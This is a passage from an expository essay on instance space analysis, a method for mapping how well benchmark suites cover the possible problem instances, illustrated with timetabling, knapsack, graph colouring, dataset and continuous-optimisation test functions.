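| Lectures | Number of lectures over all courses | −0.4607 | 0.0560 |
| Rooms | Number of rooms | −0.6749 | 0.3208 |
| Slack | Seats in all rooms less seats that the courses need | 0.6715 | 1.0739 |

Placing an instance by hand takes only multiplication and addition. If an instance, after rescaling, is one standard deviation above average in slack and average in everything else, its feature list is six zeros and a 1. Then z₁ = 1 × 0.6715 and z₂ = 1 × 1.0739, so it lands at about (0.67, 1.07), up and to the right of the centre (0, 0), where an instance that is average in every feature lands.

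An instance one standard deviation above average in courses, lectures and rooms has z₁ = −0.0952 − 0.4607 − 0.6749 = −1.23 and z₂ = 0.5218 + 0.0560 + 0.3208 = 0.90. If it is also one standard deviation below average in teacher conflicts, it moves to (−2.13, 1.16). Large instances with few teacher conflicts, such as the Udine instances, therefore lie in the upper left of the map.

The projection removes five dimensions, so some different instances now share a position. An instance one standard deviation above average in both colour sum and teacher conflicts lands at (−0.08, 0.04), very close to the average instance, because the weights of the two features nearly cancel.

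### The outer boundary

Each point on the map is an instance that somebody has found or made. To judge what is missing, one also needs to know where instances could exist, which the software estimates from the extreme values of the features.

Each feature has a lowest and a highest value. Choosing one of the two for every feature gives a "corner", and with seven features there are 2⁷ = 128 corners. Together they enclose all the instances in feature space. Many corners are implausible, however. If courses and lectures almost always rise together, no real timetable will have the most courses and the fewest lectures. The software therefore removes corners that contradict strong correlations. With a user-chosen threshold τ, the rules for any two features i and j are:

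- If their correlation is above τ, drop every corner that has one of them at its highest value and the other at its lowest.
- If their correlation is below −τ, drop every corner that has both at their highest or both at their lowest.

A single strongly correlated pair of features removes half of the corners, leaving 64. The software projects the remaining corners with the same matrix A and draws the tightest convex outline around them. By default, it takes the highest and lowest feature values from the instances already collected, so if nobody has collected a timetable with very little slack, the outline will not extend to where one would lie. Smith-Miles and Muñoz describe the outline as a boundary beyond which no instance can theoretically exist, which is too strong for the default setting. Users can replace the collected values with limits known from theory, such as 0 and 1 for the density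 of a graph.

### Predicting where an algorithm does well

Each point on the map now has a "good" or "not good" label for each algorithm. To extend the labels to the spaces between points, the software trains one support vector machine per algorithm, using only the two map coordinates as inputs. This classifier separates the two labelled groups with a line, which may be curved, placed as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. The software tunes the classifier's settings by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and checking predictions on the rest, with a different part held out each time.

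To recommend an algorithm for a new instance, the software computes the instance's coordinates and runs each algorithm's classifier on them. If several algorithms are predicted to be good, it recommends the one whose classifier has the highest precision, meaning the share of its "good" predictions that are correct. If none is, it defaults to the algorithm with the best average performance and marks the instance as having no strong algorithm.

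For timetabling, precision was 92.5% for SACP and 91.3% for TSCS. Recall, the share of good results that the classifier identifies, was lower, at 79.6% and 76.8%. Overall accuracy was 81.0% and 77.3%. TSCS was best or tied on 74.4% of all instances, so always predicting "good" for TSCS would be almost as accurate.

The precision and recall figures also imply that TSCS was best or tied on nearly half of the instances where the classifier predicted it would not be good. The map is therefore fairly trustworthy when it marks a region as strong for an algorithm, but a region marked as weak may only have mixed results.

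The algorithm recommended by the map was best or tied for best on 87.7% of instances, compared with 70.6% for always using SACP and 74.4% for always using TSCS. But the gain in timetable quality was very small. The mean number of conflicts was 959.2 for SACP, 949.9 for TSCS and 948.9 for the recommendations, and choosing the best algorithm for every instance would have given 948.1. Because the case study counts an algorithm as good only if it wins or ties, a map can show clear regions of advantage even when the advantage is very small.

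### Footprints

An algorithm's *footprint* is the region of the map where the evidence supports good performance. The software builds it from the instances with good results, in the timetabling case from observed results rather than predictions. It uses a clustering method called DBSCAN to find places where good instances lie close together, and it discards isolated ones as outliers. With r distinct good instances, a cluster needs at least

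k = max(min(⌈r/20⌉, 50), 3)

neighbours within a set radius. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, so k is never below 3 or above 50. The software then wraps a close-fitting polygon around each cluster, and the polygons together make up the footprint.

Three numbers describe a footprint:

- *Area* is its size as a percentage of the area that the collected instances occupy.
- *Density* is the number of instances per unit of area, as a percentage of the density over the whole occupied area.
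- *Purity* is the percentage of instances inside the footprint on which the algorithm is good.

Suppose a map has 1,000 instances over an area of 20 units, or 50 per unit. A footprint of 5 units that contains 300 instances, 240 of them good, has an area of 25% (5/20), a density of 120% (60/50) and a purity of 80% (240/300).

The software computes two footprints for each algorithm, one for good performance and one for best performance. Several algorithms can share a region in their "good" footprints, but if two "best" footprints overlap, the software calculates each algorithm's purity inside the overlap and removes the overlap from the algorithm with the lower purity. If the purities are equal, both algorithms keep it.

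| Footprint | Area | Density | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACP, good | 77.3% | 100.5% | 81.5% |
| TSCS, good | 80.2% | 103.7% | 82.1% |
| SACP, best | 36.5% | 89.1% | 74.7% |
| TSCS, best | 29.6% | 116.1% | 73.0% |

SACP is best over a somewhat larger region, but the instances there are sparser, and Smith-Miles and Muñoz conclude that neither algorithm has a substantial advantage. In about a third of the occupied area, neither has a "best" footprint, because there are too few instances or the results are too mixed. Purity also has to be compared with a baseline. SACP is good on 70.6% of all the instances, so the 81.5% purity of its footprint is only about 11 percentage points higher.

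*Comparative algorithm performance evaluation and prediction for the maximum clique problem* (2025), which applies ISA to finding the largest fully connected group in a network, treats a larger footprint as a sign of broader applicability. This inference is reasonable only if the instances cover the possible region well. Footprint area is a percentage of the area the collected instances occupy, so an algorithm could have a 100% footprint on a suite that fills a tenth of the space inside the outer boundary.

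### Reading coverage off the map

Before using a map to judge coverage, one should check whether the classifiers can predict algorithm performance from an instance's position. If they can't, Smith-Miles and Muñoz advise looking for better features, because the existing ones probably don't capture what makes instances hard. With those existing features, a suite could look varied on the map but be uniform in the respects that matter to the algorithms, or the reverse.

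The next step is to look for empty regions inside the outer boundary, either between the outermost instances and the boundary or in the middle of the map. Nobody has evidence about how any algorithm performs in these regions. A region may be empty because no one has looked there, or because the boundary is only an estimate and no instance can have that combination of features. Trying to generate instances there can sometimes settle which explanation is right.

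Crowded regions also matter because correlations, the projection and the classifiers all weight every instance equally, so a large batch of similar instances influences the map more than a small varied one. In the timetabling data, the random instances make up 55% of the collection and the Udine instances about 0.26%. An instance placed one standard deviation above average on the map is being compared with an average that comes almost entirely from synthetic timetables.

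Removing instances can reduce this kind of bias. MATILDA, the Melbourne group's online library, includes a map for the maximum flow problem, which is to send as much as possible through a network from one point to another. The researchers began with 8,508 instances and generated 16,893 more to fill sparse areas. They kept only 3,857 of the 25,401 for the final map, so that types with many near-copies would not dominate it.

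Smith-Miles and Muñoz report that randomly generated instances typically lie near the centre of the map, with average feature values, while instances with special structure occupy separate regions. If the real instances lie where there are no synthetic ones, results on the synthetic ones are weak evidence of performance on the real ones.

Coverage is specific to the map on which it is measured. If researchers add instances or algorithms and rerun the analysis, the software may select different features and draw different axes. To check whether a suite has narrowed over time, researchers should therefore put old and new batches on the same map, since positions on separately built maps aren't comparable.

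### What the timetabling map showed

The 21 Udine instances lie far from the random ones on the map. They are larger, and their courses have fewer teacher conflicts, which suggests that teachers at Udine take part in fewer classes than in the generated instances. The real-world-like instances are nearer to the Udine ones but still have more teacher conflicts. The map thus indicates which generator parameter to change next.

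SACP and TSCS tied on 68% of the random instances, compared with 17% of the real-world-like ones. The ties are concentrated in the lower right of the map, where teacher conflicts are frequent. Some of those instances are easy for both algorithms and others are hard for both, with many violated constraints in each solution. A researcher who used only the random generator would have had more than 4,000 instances but a clear winner on only 1,432 of them.

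Where teacher conflicts are fewer, which algorithm does better depends on slack. SACP is best when the rooms have more than about 400 spare seats, and TSCS is best when they have between 200 and 400. With fewer than 200, they perform similarly. A university could use this pattern to choose between the two, but it doesn't show in the overall averages. However, the researchers had tuned the real-world-like instances to separate these same algorithms, so we can't tell from the map how often real timetables would separate them.

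The Udine instances hardly separate the algorithms. TSCS won ten, SACP won eight and three were ties, which is about what chance would give. Both algorithms found timetables with low objective values, and when one beat the other, the margin was very small. Smith-Miles and Muñoz conclude that the instances have limited value as discriminating benchmarks, at least for these two algorithms.

The qualification matters because both algorithms were among the best in a competition that used those instances, so we would expect them to do well there. Instances that all good entrants handle cannot rank those entrants. A weaker algorithm, or one of a different kind, might have struggled. The map therefore shows that the competition set can no longer distinguish the leading algorithms, but it does not show why.

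Smith-Miles and Muñoz recommended adding more real instances and a wider range of algorithms. A 2022 study by De Coster, Musliu and colleagues did both, adding 54 real instances and testing exact solvers as well as heuristics. It also considered 1,857 candidate features and used new generators to fill the map.

### Software

Smith-Miles and Muñoz wrote their toolkit in MATLAB, a commercial programming environment. The MATILDA website runs the same toolkit and lets people upload results without writing code. Muñoz reports in *MATILDA* that the site has more than 200 registered users and has received more than 3,000 jobs since its launch in 2019. He has led a rebuild of the site since 2023 and expected to launch the new version in mid-2026. His *InstanceSpace* page shows that the MATLAB toolkit stayed at version 0.3.3 from March 2023 until 2026, when versions 0.9.0, 0.9.1 and 0.9.2 were released.

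The MATLAB tools for instance space analysis have two Python versions. The older one, *PyISpace*, contains only part of the tools, and piwheels lists its latest release as July 2023. Güzel, Khare and colleagues (2025) wrote a fuller one, *instancespace*, because the MATLAB code made the website slow to scale and because a Python package is easier to connect to other benchmarking tools. It reproduces the published pipeline and lets users run its stages separately. In May 2026, PyPI, the public index of Python packages, still listed it at version 0.2.1, with a warning that it is research code without guarantees.

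The demonstration that Güzel and colleagues include with the package compares first-fit decreasing with another bin packing heuristic, DJD1_2. Each does well on about 80% of the instances, and neither has any "best" footprint, so neither is clearly better in any region of the map. Choosing between them by each instance's position on the map still raises the share of good results to 93%.

In *ISA3*, Simpson, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) extended the map to three dimensions, because two can discard useful information and become crowded as features and algorithms are added. They also introduced a new way of building footprints in two or three dimensions, which they describe as more robust. For anomaly detection methods, the new maps showed regions of strength for algorithms that had looked weak before. Muñoz, in *Publications*, lists further work under review in 2026, including a different projection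 for algorithm selection and a map that places algorithm settings alongside instances.

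## What do the maps show about suites for combinatorial problems?

The timetabling map compares three sources of instances, but Hooker's complaint is about how suites develop over time. Checking it requires a problem whose test instances have a history that can be traced, and the 0–1 knapsack problem comes closest to meeting this requirement. *Revisiting where are the hard knapsack problems? via Instance Space Analysis* (Smith-Miles, Christiansen and Muñoz, 2021) lists the kinds of instance used in earlier papers and places them all on one map.

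### Twenty-five years of knapsack tests

In the 0–1 knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a profit, and is either packed whole or left out. The aim is to maximise total profit without exceeding the knapsack's capacity. Suppose the capacity is 10 and there are three items, one with weight 6 and profit 9 and two with weight 5 and profit 7. A greedy heuristic that takes items in order of profit per unit of weight picks the first item, has no room for another, and earns 9. If it could cut items up, it would add four-fifths of a second item and earn 14.6. Since profits are whole numbers, no packing of whole items can earn more than 14. The two items of weight 5 earn exactly 14, so a solver that finds them can stop. An instance is hard when bounds like this leave many possible packings to check.

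Researchers usually generate test instances at random. They draw each weight between 1 and a limit R, such as 1,000, and set the profit by a rule that defines the class of instance. Four rules have dominated:

| Class | Rule for the profit | Profit of an item with weight 500 (R = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | Any number from 1 to R | 1 to 1,000 |
| Weakly correlated | Within R/10 of the weight | 400 to 600 |
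| Strongly correlated | The weight plus R/10 | 600 |
| Subset sum | Equal to the weight | 500 |

All four classes appear in each of the eight papers that Smith-Miles and colleagues tabulated, which date from 1980 to 2005. Of the other classes, two appear in four papers each, one in three papers and nine in only one paper each.

This is good evidence that researchers inherited their tests, but not that the suite narrowed, because later papers kept the four old classes and added new ones. Seven of the eight papers are also by Silvano Martello, David Pisinger and Paolo Toth, alone or together, so the table follows one line of solver development more than a whole field.

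Chvátal's *Hard Knapsack Problems*, published in 1980 like the oldest paper in the table, identified a different class of instances. On these, solvers that combine the main techniques need time that grows exponentially with the square root of the input size. The class was of little use for testing, because its numbers have about as many digits as the instance has items, and most solvers can only handle numbers of ordinary size.

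### Pisinger's question

By 1999 the classical tests were no longer much of a challenge. That year, Martello, Pisinger and Toth presented the solver COMBO in *Dynamic Programming and Strong Bounds for the 0-1 Knapsack Problem*. It solved all the classical tests, with up to 10,000 items, in less than 0.2 seconds.

Pisinger (2005), in *Where are the hard knapsack problems?*, noted that very few real knapsack instances had appeared in the literature, so people had designed their algorithms around synthetic ones. On his computer, the COMBO algorithm solved the classical instances in 5 milliseconds or less on average, and the difficult ones took no more than about ten times as long as the easy ones. He asked whether such results meant that the problem was easy, and thought a reader could wrongly conclude that it needed no more research.

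He made the tests harder in two ways. One was to keep the classical rules and raise R. Uncorrelated and weakly correlated instances hardly changed in difficulty, but almost all other classes became harder. With R at ten million, COMBO and the older solver MINKNAP often ran out of memory.

His other approach was to keep R at 1,000 and change the structure so that the usual bounds would work badly, which gave six new classes. In the *profit ceiling* class, the profit is the weight rounded up to a multiple of 3, so items with weights 499, 500 and 501 all have a profit of 501. In the three *spanner* classes, every item is a multiple of one of two small items, so an instance has at most two different ratios of profit to weight. In the *multiple strongly correlated* class, the profit is the weight plus 300 if the weight is divisible by 6, and plus 200 otherwise. In the *circle* class, profits plotted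 against weights lie on an arc.

With 10,000 items, COMBO's average time on these classes ranged from 97 milliseconds (multiple strongly correlated) to 2.4 seconds (profit ceiling). Two older solvers, MT2 and EXPKNAP, failed on four of the classes even at 100 items, although Pisinger allowed an hour for each batch of 100 instances.

Pisinger showed that the classical classes made the knapsack problem look easier than it is. He chose his new classes because existing bounds fail on them, and he did not show that they are more typical of real use. He suggested that weakly correlated instances, which are easy, are perhaps the most realistic in management, since the return on an investment is usually roughly proportional to the sum invested. The classical suite could therefore be a fair guide for some users while understating how hard knapsack problems can get.

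Pisinger's classes of knapsack instances have since become shared tests themselves. The dataset *Pisinger's knapsack instances in OPB format* (2020) provides them in the file format of a solver competition.

### The knapsack map

Smith-Miles and colleagues generated 4,000 instances, 200 from each of 20 classes, with 1,000 items per instance and R = 1,000. Sixteen classes came from the literature, including Pisinger's six, and four were new. Within each class, they raised the capacity in even steps from near zero to near the total weight of the items.

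The mapping study did not reuse old instance files, and it varied some parameters that the original studies had fixed. In the strongly correlated class, for example, the amount added to the weight ranged from 50 to 150, whereas earlier studies usually added 100. Each class is therefore probably more spread out on the map than the instances people actually used.

They ran three exact solvers. EXPKNAP uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and discards those that cannot contain the best solution. MINKNAP and COMBO use dynamic programming, which builds the best solution from the solutions of smaller problems. All three begin with a small "core" of items near the point where the greedy heuristic runs out of room. Because all three find the optimum, they compared running times and called a solver "good" on an instance if its time was within 20% of the fastest.

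The researchers defined 23 features of an instance. They also measured 21 of these on the smaller problem left after a quick test fixes some items as in or out, which gave 44 features in total. The software kept eight, including the share of item pairs in which one item is at least as light and at least as profitable as the other, and the share of items that the quick test fixes.

For COMBO and MINKNAP, the hardest instances lie in the lower left and lower middle of the map. Both of these features are low there, which means that few items are obviously better than others and the quick test settles few items. The hard area has two dense clusters with only a few instances between them.

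The right-hand cluster contains the strongly correlated class and its relatives. The left-hand cluster contains classes in which many items have the same ratio of profit to weight, such as subset sum. Pisinger's new classes from 2005 mostly fall in these two clusters. His circle and multiple strongly correlated instances lie just above the older strongly correlated ones, and his spanner and profit ceiling instances share a cluster with subset sum. The new classes therefore added harder instances in regions the older classes already covered and left the gap between the clusters nearly empty. This looks more like drift towards hardness than instance selection.

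Instances that are close together on the map can differ in difficulty. Subset sum instances are typically easy for all three solvers, while many of the spanner instances in the same cluster are fairly difficult for all three.

### How far can one trust the gap?

Few of the 4,000 instances lie between the clusters. The claim that the literature had overlooked a kind of instance is an inference from that observation, and two details complicate it.

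Smith-Miles and colleagues designed their four new classes to fill holes in earlier, unpublished maps and extend their boundaries. The published map includes these classes, so a map of the 16 older ones alone would presumably look emptier.

The position of one new class also seems to be partly an artefact of the projection. Its instances follow the profit ceiling rule but have only heavy items, and the hardest of them are harder for COMBO than any others in the first map. They belong structurally with the left-hand cluster but appear near the right-hand one, with a few extending into the gap, mainly because one of the eight features, the profit of the least profitable item, is high for them.

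To test the map, the researchers marked 26 target points in sparse areas and along the boundary, evolved 1,300 instances towards them and reran the whole analysis. The gaps shrank considerably, and the misplaced class moved close to related classes. The software selected ten features this time, five of them from the first set. COMBO was still recommended almost everywhere on the map, with MINKNAP recommended only in a small area of easy instances.

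The gaps in the literature had given a poor picture of what makes knapsack instances hard, but COMBO, the solver favoured by the classical results, was still a good choice. This is limited reassurance, because the three solvers take similar approaches. The researchers also tried CPLEX, a commercial general-purpose solver, and another dynamic programming code, but both were competitive with COMBO on only a small part of the map. They would like to repeat the analysis if someone develops a solver that works differently from COMBO and rivals it on hard instances.

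Their conclusions apply to problems with 1,000 items and fairly small weights and profits, and they warn against extending the results to problems where any of these is much larger. All the instances are synthetic, so the map cannot show how closely any class resembles real knapsack problems.

### Did tuning leave a trace?

The study's running times allow a rough check for method overfitting, because the classical classes existed before the solvers MINKNAP (1997) and COMBO (1999) and Pisinger's classes came after both.

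| Class | In use since | COMBO (ms) | MINKNAP (ms) | MINKNAP ÷ COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 1980 or earlier | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Weakly correlated | 1980 or earlier | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Strongly correlated | 1980 or earlier | 0.33 | 8.20 | 25 |
| Subset sum | 1980 or earlier | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| Spanner, uncorrelated | 2005 | 2.82 | 3.45 | 1.2 |
| Spanner, weakly correlated | 2005 | 5.28 | 6.32 | 1.2 |
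| Spanner, strongly correlated | 2005 | 7.94 | 6.65 | 0.8 |
| Multiple strongly correlated | 2005 | 2.42 | 4.48 | 1.9 |
| Profit ceiling | 2005 | 9.33 | 10.86 | 1.2 |
| Circle | 2005 | 2.77 | 4.38 | 1.6 |

COMBO takes more than 40 times as long on the average 2005 class as on the average classical one, which confirms Pisinger's point. It is 25 times faster than MINKNAP on strongly correlated instances, which it was designed to solve faster than earlier solvers did. On the 2005 classes, which did not exist when it was designed, it is at most twice as fast as MINKNAP, and on one of them it is slower.

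Method overfitting would produce this pattern, but so would Pisinger's choice of classes, because he looked for instances on which bounds work badly and most of what COMBO adds to MINKNAP is there to tighten bounds. The four classes that Smith-Miles and colleagues designed are a fairer test, because they aimed to fill the map rather than to defeat a technique. COMBO is faster on all four, by factors of 1.2 to 3.8. I would conclude only that COMBO's big lead is specific to the classes its makers worked on, that a small lead carries over to most others, and that nothing suggests the specialisation made it worse elsewhere.

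One older class of instances, even–odd subset sum, disproportionately affects the averages. Every weight is even, and each item's profit equals its weight. If the capacity is odd, no selection of items can fill the knapsack, but the usual bound equals the full capacity, so a solver may have to rule out a huge number of selections. COMBO removes any common factor from the weights and averages 0.07 milliseconds on this class, while MINKNAP averages 651 milliseconds.

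Averaged over all 20 classes, MINKNAP takes 36.8 milliseconds and COMBO takes 2.8, a thirteenfold difference. Without the even–odd subset sum class, the averages are 4.5 and 2.9 milliseconds, so COMBO's measured advantage depends largely on whether the suite includes that class.

### Graph colouring

Graph colouring means colouring each point of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, using as few colours as possible. Much of the field's shared test material comes from the Second DIMACS Implementation Challenge, a 1992 contest that put a suite of differently structured graphs into the public domain.

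Lewis, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *A Wide-Ranging Computational Comparison of High-Performance Graph Colouring Algorithms*, reported that researchers often concentrate on getting good results on only some of the benchmark graphs, and that some tune their algorithms with knowledge an ordinary user would not have, such as the smallest number of colours a graph needs. Many algorithms fix the number of colours, try to remove all the clashes, and start again with one colour fewer each time they succeed, so someone who knows the smallest number can set it from the start.

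Lewis and colleagues ran six algorithms without any such knowledge on more than 5,000 graphs, both artificial and real. The experiment took over 40,000 trials and more than a decade of computing time. Each algorithm beat all the others on at least one occasion.

*Towards objective measures of algorithm performance across instance space* (Smith-Miles, Baatar and colleagues, 2014) used an early form of instance space analysis to reanalyse a published comparison of graph colouring heuristics. Lewis was an author of both papers. According to MATILDA's *Optimization Problems*, the 2014 map used eight leading heuristics and the benchmark graphs common in the literature. In small areas of the map, the heuristic with the best average performance is less suitable than others. The researchers could also predict with high accuracy how the heuristics would perform on unseen graphs from the graphs' features.

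The pockets were observed in the collected graphs, and the predictions extend that observation to new graphs. Neither takes into account the age of the graphs or the number of papers that had used them, so the study is evidence that averages hide reversals, but not of what causes them. A later study of graphs with 100 points, some of them evolved to fill gaps, also challenged conclusions based only on existing generators.

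Researchers could test for tuning here by comparing algorithms from before and after the suite appeared. One of the six algorithms, TabuCol, dates from 1987, before the DIMACS suite, and two of the others are later methods that use a version of it. The comparison by Lewis and colleagues covers a wide enough range of graphs to be a good starting point.

### Datasets and software

The same issue arises with two maps from outside optimisation. One covers the UCI repository, a collection of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, that researchers use to test classifiers (programs that learn to sort cases into categories). Muñoz and colleagues argued that researchers knew these datasets well after using them so intensively, and that this knowledge "inevitably" leads to algorithms biased towards the datasets' known properties. They worried most about applications such as medical diagnosis,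 where a classifier that does well on popular datasets might fail on an unfamiliar kind.

The researchers mapped 235 datasets, 210 from UCI, using ten popular classifiers. The map has pockets of easy datasets and pockets of hard ones, and the researchers went on to propose a way of generating datasets to make the collection more diverse. They left out larger datasets to save computing time, so none has more than 11,055 observations, and the absence of big datasets from the map isn't evidence of a gap in UCI. They included each dataset with missing values twice, once as it was and once with the values filled in, so the map contains pairs of near-copies.

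The over-tuning claim motivated this study but is not one of its findings. The analysis uses the datasets' statistical properties and the classifiers' accuracy, neither of which shows how long people had been working with a dataset. All ten classifiers ran with default settings, so any fitting to UCI would have to be in those defaults or in the design of the methods.

The other map covers search-based software testing, in which a program searches for inputs that exercise as much of a piece of code as possible. *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (Neelofar and colleagues, 2023) uses classes, which are self-contained units of code, as the instances. Classes from Commons Collections, a widely used library of data structures, occupy a small part of the map where the instances are easy. SF110, a collection of 110 open-source projects, spreads much more widely but still has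 sparse regions.

A testing tool that researchers had evaluated only on Commons Collections would thus have faced little difficulty, whether or not anyone had tuned it. The sparse regions in SF110 are weaker evidence, because Neelofar and colleagues filtered the classes before they built the map, which may have created some of the gaps. Commons Collections also shows that a benchmark can be narrow without the process that Hooker described. Programmers wrote the library for practical use, not to evaluate testing tools, and code from a single library with a single purpose is likely to be similar.

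### Newer ways to measure coverage

Gaps judged by eye on a two-dimensional map can be disputed, and some recent work measures coverage with a number instead. *MOSAIC* (2026) presents a system in which problem instances and heuristics written with a language model evolve against each other. It divides the range of each feature into intervals to form a grid, and the coverage ratio is the share of cells that contain at least one instance. With two features and ten intervals each, a set that reaches 12 of the 100 cells has a ratio of 12%.

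The ratio does not depend on a projection or on the choice of algorithms, but it does depend heavily on the grid. Five features with ten intervals each give 100,000 cells, so even the 6,195 instances of BPPLIB could fill at most 6.2% of them. Some cells, like some empty regions of a map, may be impossible to fill. The ratio is therefore useful for comparing sets on the same grid but almost meaningless alone. *MOSAIC* also reports the average optimality gap and the spread of gaps between heuristics, which is sensible because a set can fill many cells without separating the algorithms.

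*Feature-based Evolutionary Diversity Optimization of Discriminating Instances for Chance-constrained Optimization Problems* (2025) offers a clue about how clusters arise. It studies problems with uncertain costs, where a solution has to stay within a limit with high probability. With the conventional method, the researchers evolved each instance separately, from a different random start, so that algorithms would perform differently on it. The instances still ended up close together in average expected cost and average variance of cost. They spread out only when the procedure also rewarded variety, and even then some features remained poorly covered.

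In this experiment, selecting instances because they separated the algorithms available at the time was enough to produce a cluster, without any influence from journals, reputations or inherited files. People who assemble benchmark suites often select instances the same way.

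## What do the maps show about suites of artificial test functions?

In *black-box continuous optimisation*, the variables are real numbers, such as the thicknesses of the steel panels in a car, and the algorithm learns about the problem only by proposing values and receiving a score. Each score may come from a slow simulation or a physical experiment, so researchers develop their algorithms on artificial functions that a computer can evaluate almost instantly. Most test problems are therefore formulas that nobody needs to solve for their own sake, whereas generated knapsack problems at least consist of lists of items, as real ones do.

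### Two families of suite

BBOB, short for Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking, dates from 2009 and has 24 functions. The search takes place in a box where every variable lies between −5 and 5, and users choose the number of variables. The designers sorted the functions into five groups:

- separable functions, which one can minimise one variable at a time
- functions whose valleys are at most moderately elongated
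- functions with a single, very elongated valley
- functions with many local minima and a clear overall trend towards the best one
- functions with many local minima and little overall trend

Users can shift and rotate a function to make new versions, so an algorithm can't profit from an optimum that always sits at the centre. A workshop at GECCO, a yearly conference on evolutionary computation, collected and published results on the suite, so newcomers can compare an algorithm with older ones without rerunning them. In *BBOB Instance Analysis*, Kononova (2022) notes that the suite has been a standard for over a decade and argues that the design of such popular suites implicitly guides algorithm design.

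The other family comes from competitions at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC). Yazdani, Peng and colleagues (2025) report in *PORTAL* that the 2005 set had 25 functions and the 2014 set had 30. The organisers start from classical formulas and shift, rotate and combine them. Lang and Engelbrecht (2021) note in *An Exploratory Landscape Analysis-Based Benchmark Suite* that the set changes each year but reuses many functions with new shifts and rotations, while BBOB has stayed the same since 2009.

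Hooker's argument about instance selection therefore applies only weakly to BBOB. No stream of papers has added functions to it, so tuning can't have narrowed it. If the suite is narrow, it was narrow from the start, because of which difficulties its designers considered instructive. Methods may still have become fitted to it.

### Turning a function into numbers

A formula has no obvious features like the number of items in a knapsack. Researchers instead use *exploratory landscape analysis* (ELA), which estimates a function's shape by evaluating it at points spread over the box and computing statistics from the points and their values. According to *Does Dimensionality Reduction via Random Projections Preserve Landscape Features?* (2026), people use these statistics to compare and classify problems and to select or configure algorithms.

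One common feature, R², measures how well a quadratic formula fits the sample. It is the share of the variation in the function's values that the formula explains. For one variable between −5 and 5, the bowl x² has an R² of 1. Adding ripples, as in x² + 10(1 − cos 2πx), lowers it to about 0.52, a sign that the function is not a simple bowl.

Another feature measures elongation. The software fits a quadratic and divides the smallest squared-term coefficient by the largest, ignoring signs. For x² + y² the ratio is 1, and for x² + 100y² it is 0.01.

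A third, *information content*, measures ruggedness. The software steps from one sampled point to a neighbouring one and records whether the function's value goes up, goes down or stays about the same. Long runs of the same change indicate a smooth landscape, and an unpredictable sequence indicates a rugged one.

These numbers depend on the box as well as the function, so shifting a function can change them. A straight line explains none of the variation in x² between −5 and 5, but it explains 91% of the variation in (x − 4)², because most of the bowl inside the box now slopes in one direction. If the box for the rippled function above ran from −100 to 100, the ripples would be tiny compared with the bowl, and the quadratic R² would exceed 0.999. This matters for comparing BBOB with the CEC sets, whose boxes run from −100 to 100, unless the designers rescale the formulas.

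The effect of shifts is visible in BBOB itself. Kononova's analysis of 500 versions of each function finds that, for many of the 24, the features differ widely between versions. The transformations seem to preserve a function's high-level properties, but the differences can matter in practice when an algorithm must stay within the bounds of the search space. The share of a map that BBOB fills therefore depends partly on how many versions of each function researchers include.

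### Mapping BBOB

Muñoz and Smith-Miles, in *Performance Analysis of Continuous Black-Box Optimization Algorithms via Footprints in Instance Space* (2017), built the first of two maps of BBOB. They used 15 versions of each function at each of four sizes (2, 5, 10 and 20 variables), which gave 1,440 instances. They computed 18 features from 1,000 sample points per variable and used five of them to make the map. The map preserved 89% of the variation in those five features.

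They used published results for five algorithms. BIPOP-CMA-ES samples a cloud of points, reshapes the cloud towards the better ones, and restarts with clouds of different sizes. (1+1)-CMA-ES is a simpler version that keeps one point at a time. BFGS estimates slopes and follows them downhill, Nelder–Mead moves a small cluster of points around, and LSstep searches along one variable at a time. An algorithm counted as solving an instance if at least one run got within 10⁻⁸ of the target value in at most 10,000 evaluations per variable.

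| Algorithm | Instances solved | Instances where fastest | Area of "best" footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPOP-CMA-ES | 95.8% | 42.7% | 23.8% |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 65.6% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| Nelder–Mead | 59.4% | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| BFGS | 43.8% | 15.6% | 2.7% |
| LSstep | 30.2% | 9.4% | 3.5% |

(The first two columns of figures cover the third of the instances that the researchers held back for testing.)

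LSstep solves the fewest instances in total, but the map shows that it does well on two separable functions, in a region where BIPOP-CMA-ES fails. The "best" footprints leave 32.5% of the occupied area without a clear winner. The map also has gaps, and a long tail of functions with many local minima lies apart from the rest.

Nelder–Mead has the largest footprint, although it is fastest on only a quarter of the instances. It does best on instances with few variables, which are more spread out on this map. Muñoz and Smith-Miles attribute the crowding of instances with many variables to sampling, because the features distinguish functions less well as the number of variables grows. Some of Nelder–Mead's footprint area is therefore a product of the measuring method.

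Muñoz and Smith-Miles published the second map in *Generating New Space-Filling Test Instances for Continuous Black-Box Optimization*. It covers 6,480 instances, with 30 versions of each function and from 2 to 100 variables. The researchers reduced 33 features to eight that overlap less. The functions occupied a limited area of the map, with much empty space around them.

To find out whether other functions could lie in that space, the researchers evolved new formulas towards chosen positions. They had three kinds of target:

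- When they aimed at the features of existing BBOB functions, the new formulas matched them closely.
- When they aimed at new combinations of all eight features, within the range of values already seen in BBOB, the errors were about three times as large. Most of the resulting functions still landed near BBOB.
- When they aimed directly at positions on the two-dimensional map, including positions far outside BBOB's area, they hit most of them almost exactly.

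The last result does not prove that BBOB misses most of the possible functions. The map keeps only 51% of the variation in the eight features, so infinitely many combinations of features share each position, and the search needed to find only one. The evolved functions at the outer edge were mostly flat with no visible structure, and probably few users need to minimise such functions. Between the edge and BBOB, however, there were functions with ridges, deep basins and regular grids of minima. Even randomly generated formulas covered a wider area than BBOB. Together, these results are good evidence that BBOB leaves out functions with recognisable structure, but the empty area on the map does not measure how many.

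Muñoz and Smith-Miles acknowledge further limits. The map may be overfitted to the suite they used to build it, some empty areas may be unreachable, and ELA features reflect existing ideas about what makes a problem hard.

The new functions were generally harder than BBOB for the three algorithms tested, BIPOP-CMA-ES, BFGS and Nelder–Mead. An instance was *uniquely hard* for one algorithm if the other two solved it roughly within a fixed budget and that algorithm needed at least ten times as many evaluations. Of the 333 new instances that were uniquely easy or hard for some algorithm, 275 were uniquely hard for BFGS, which needs usable slopes that the evolution was not designed to provide.

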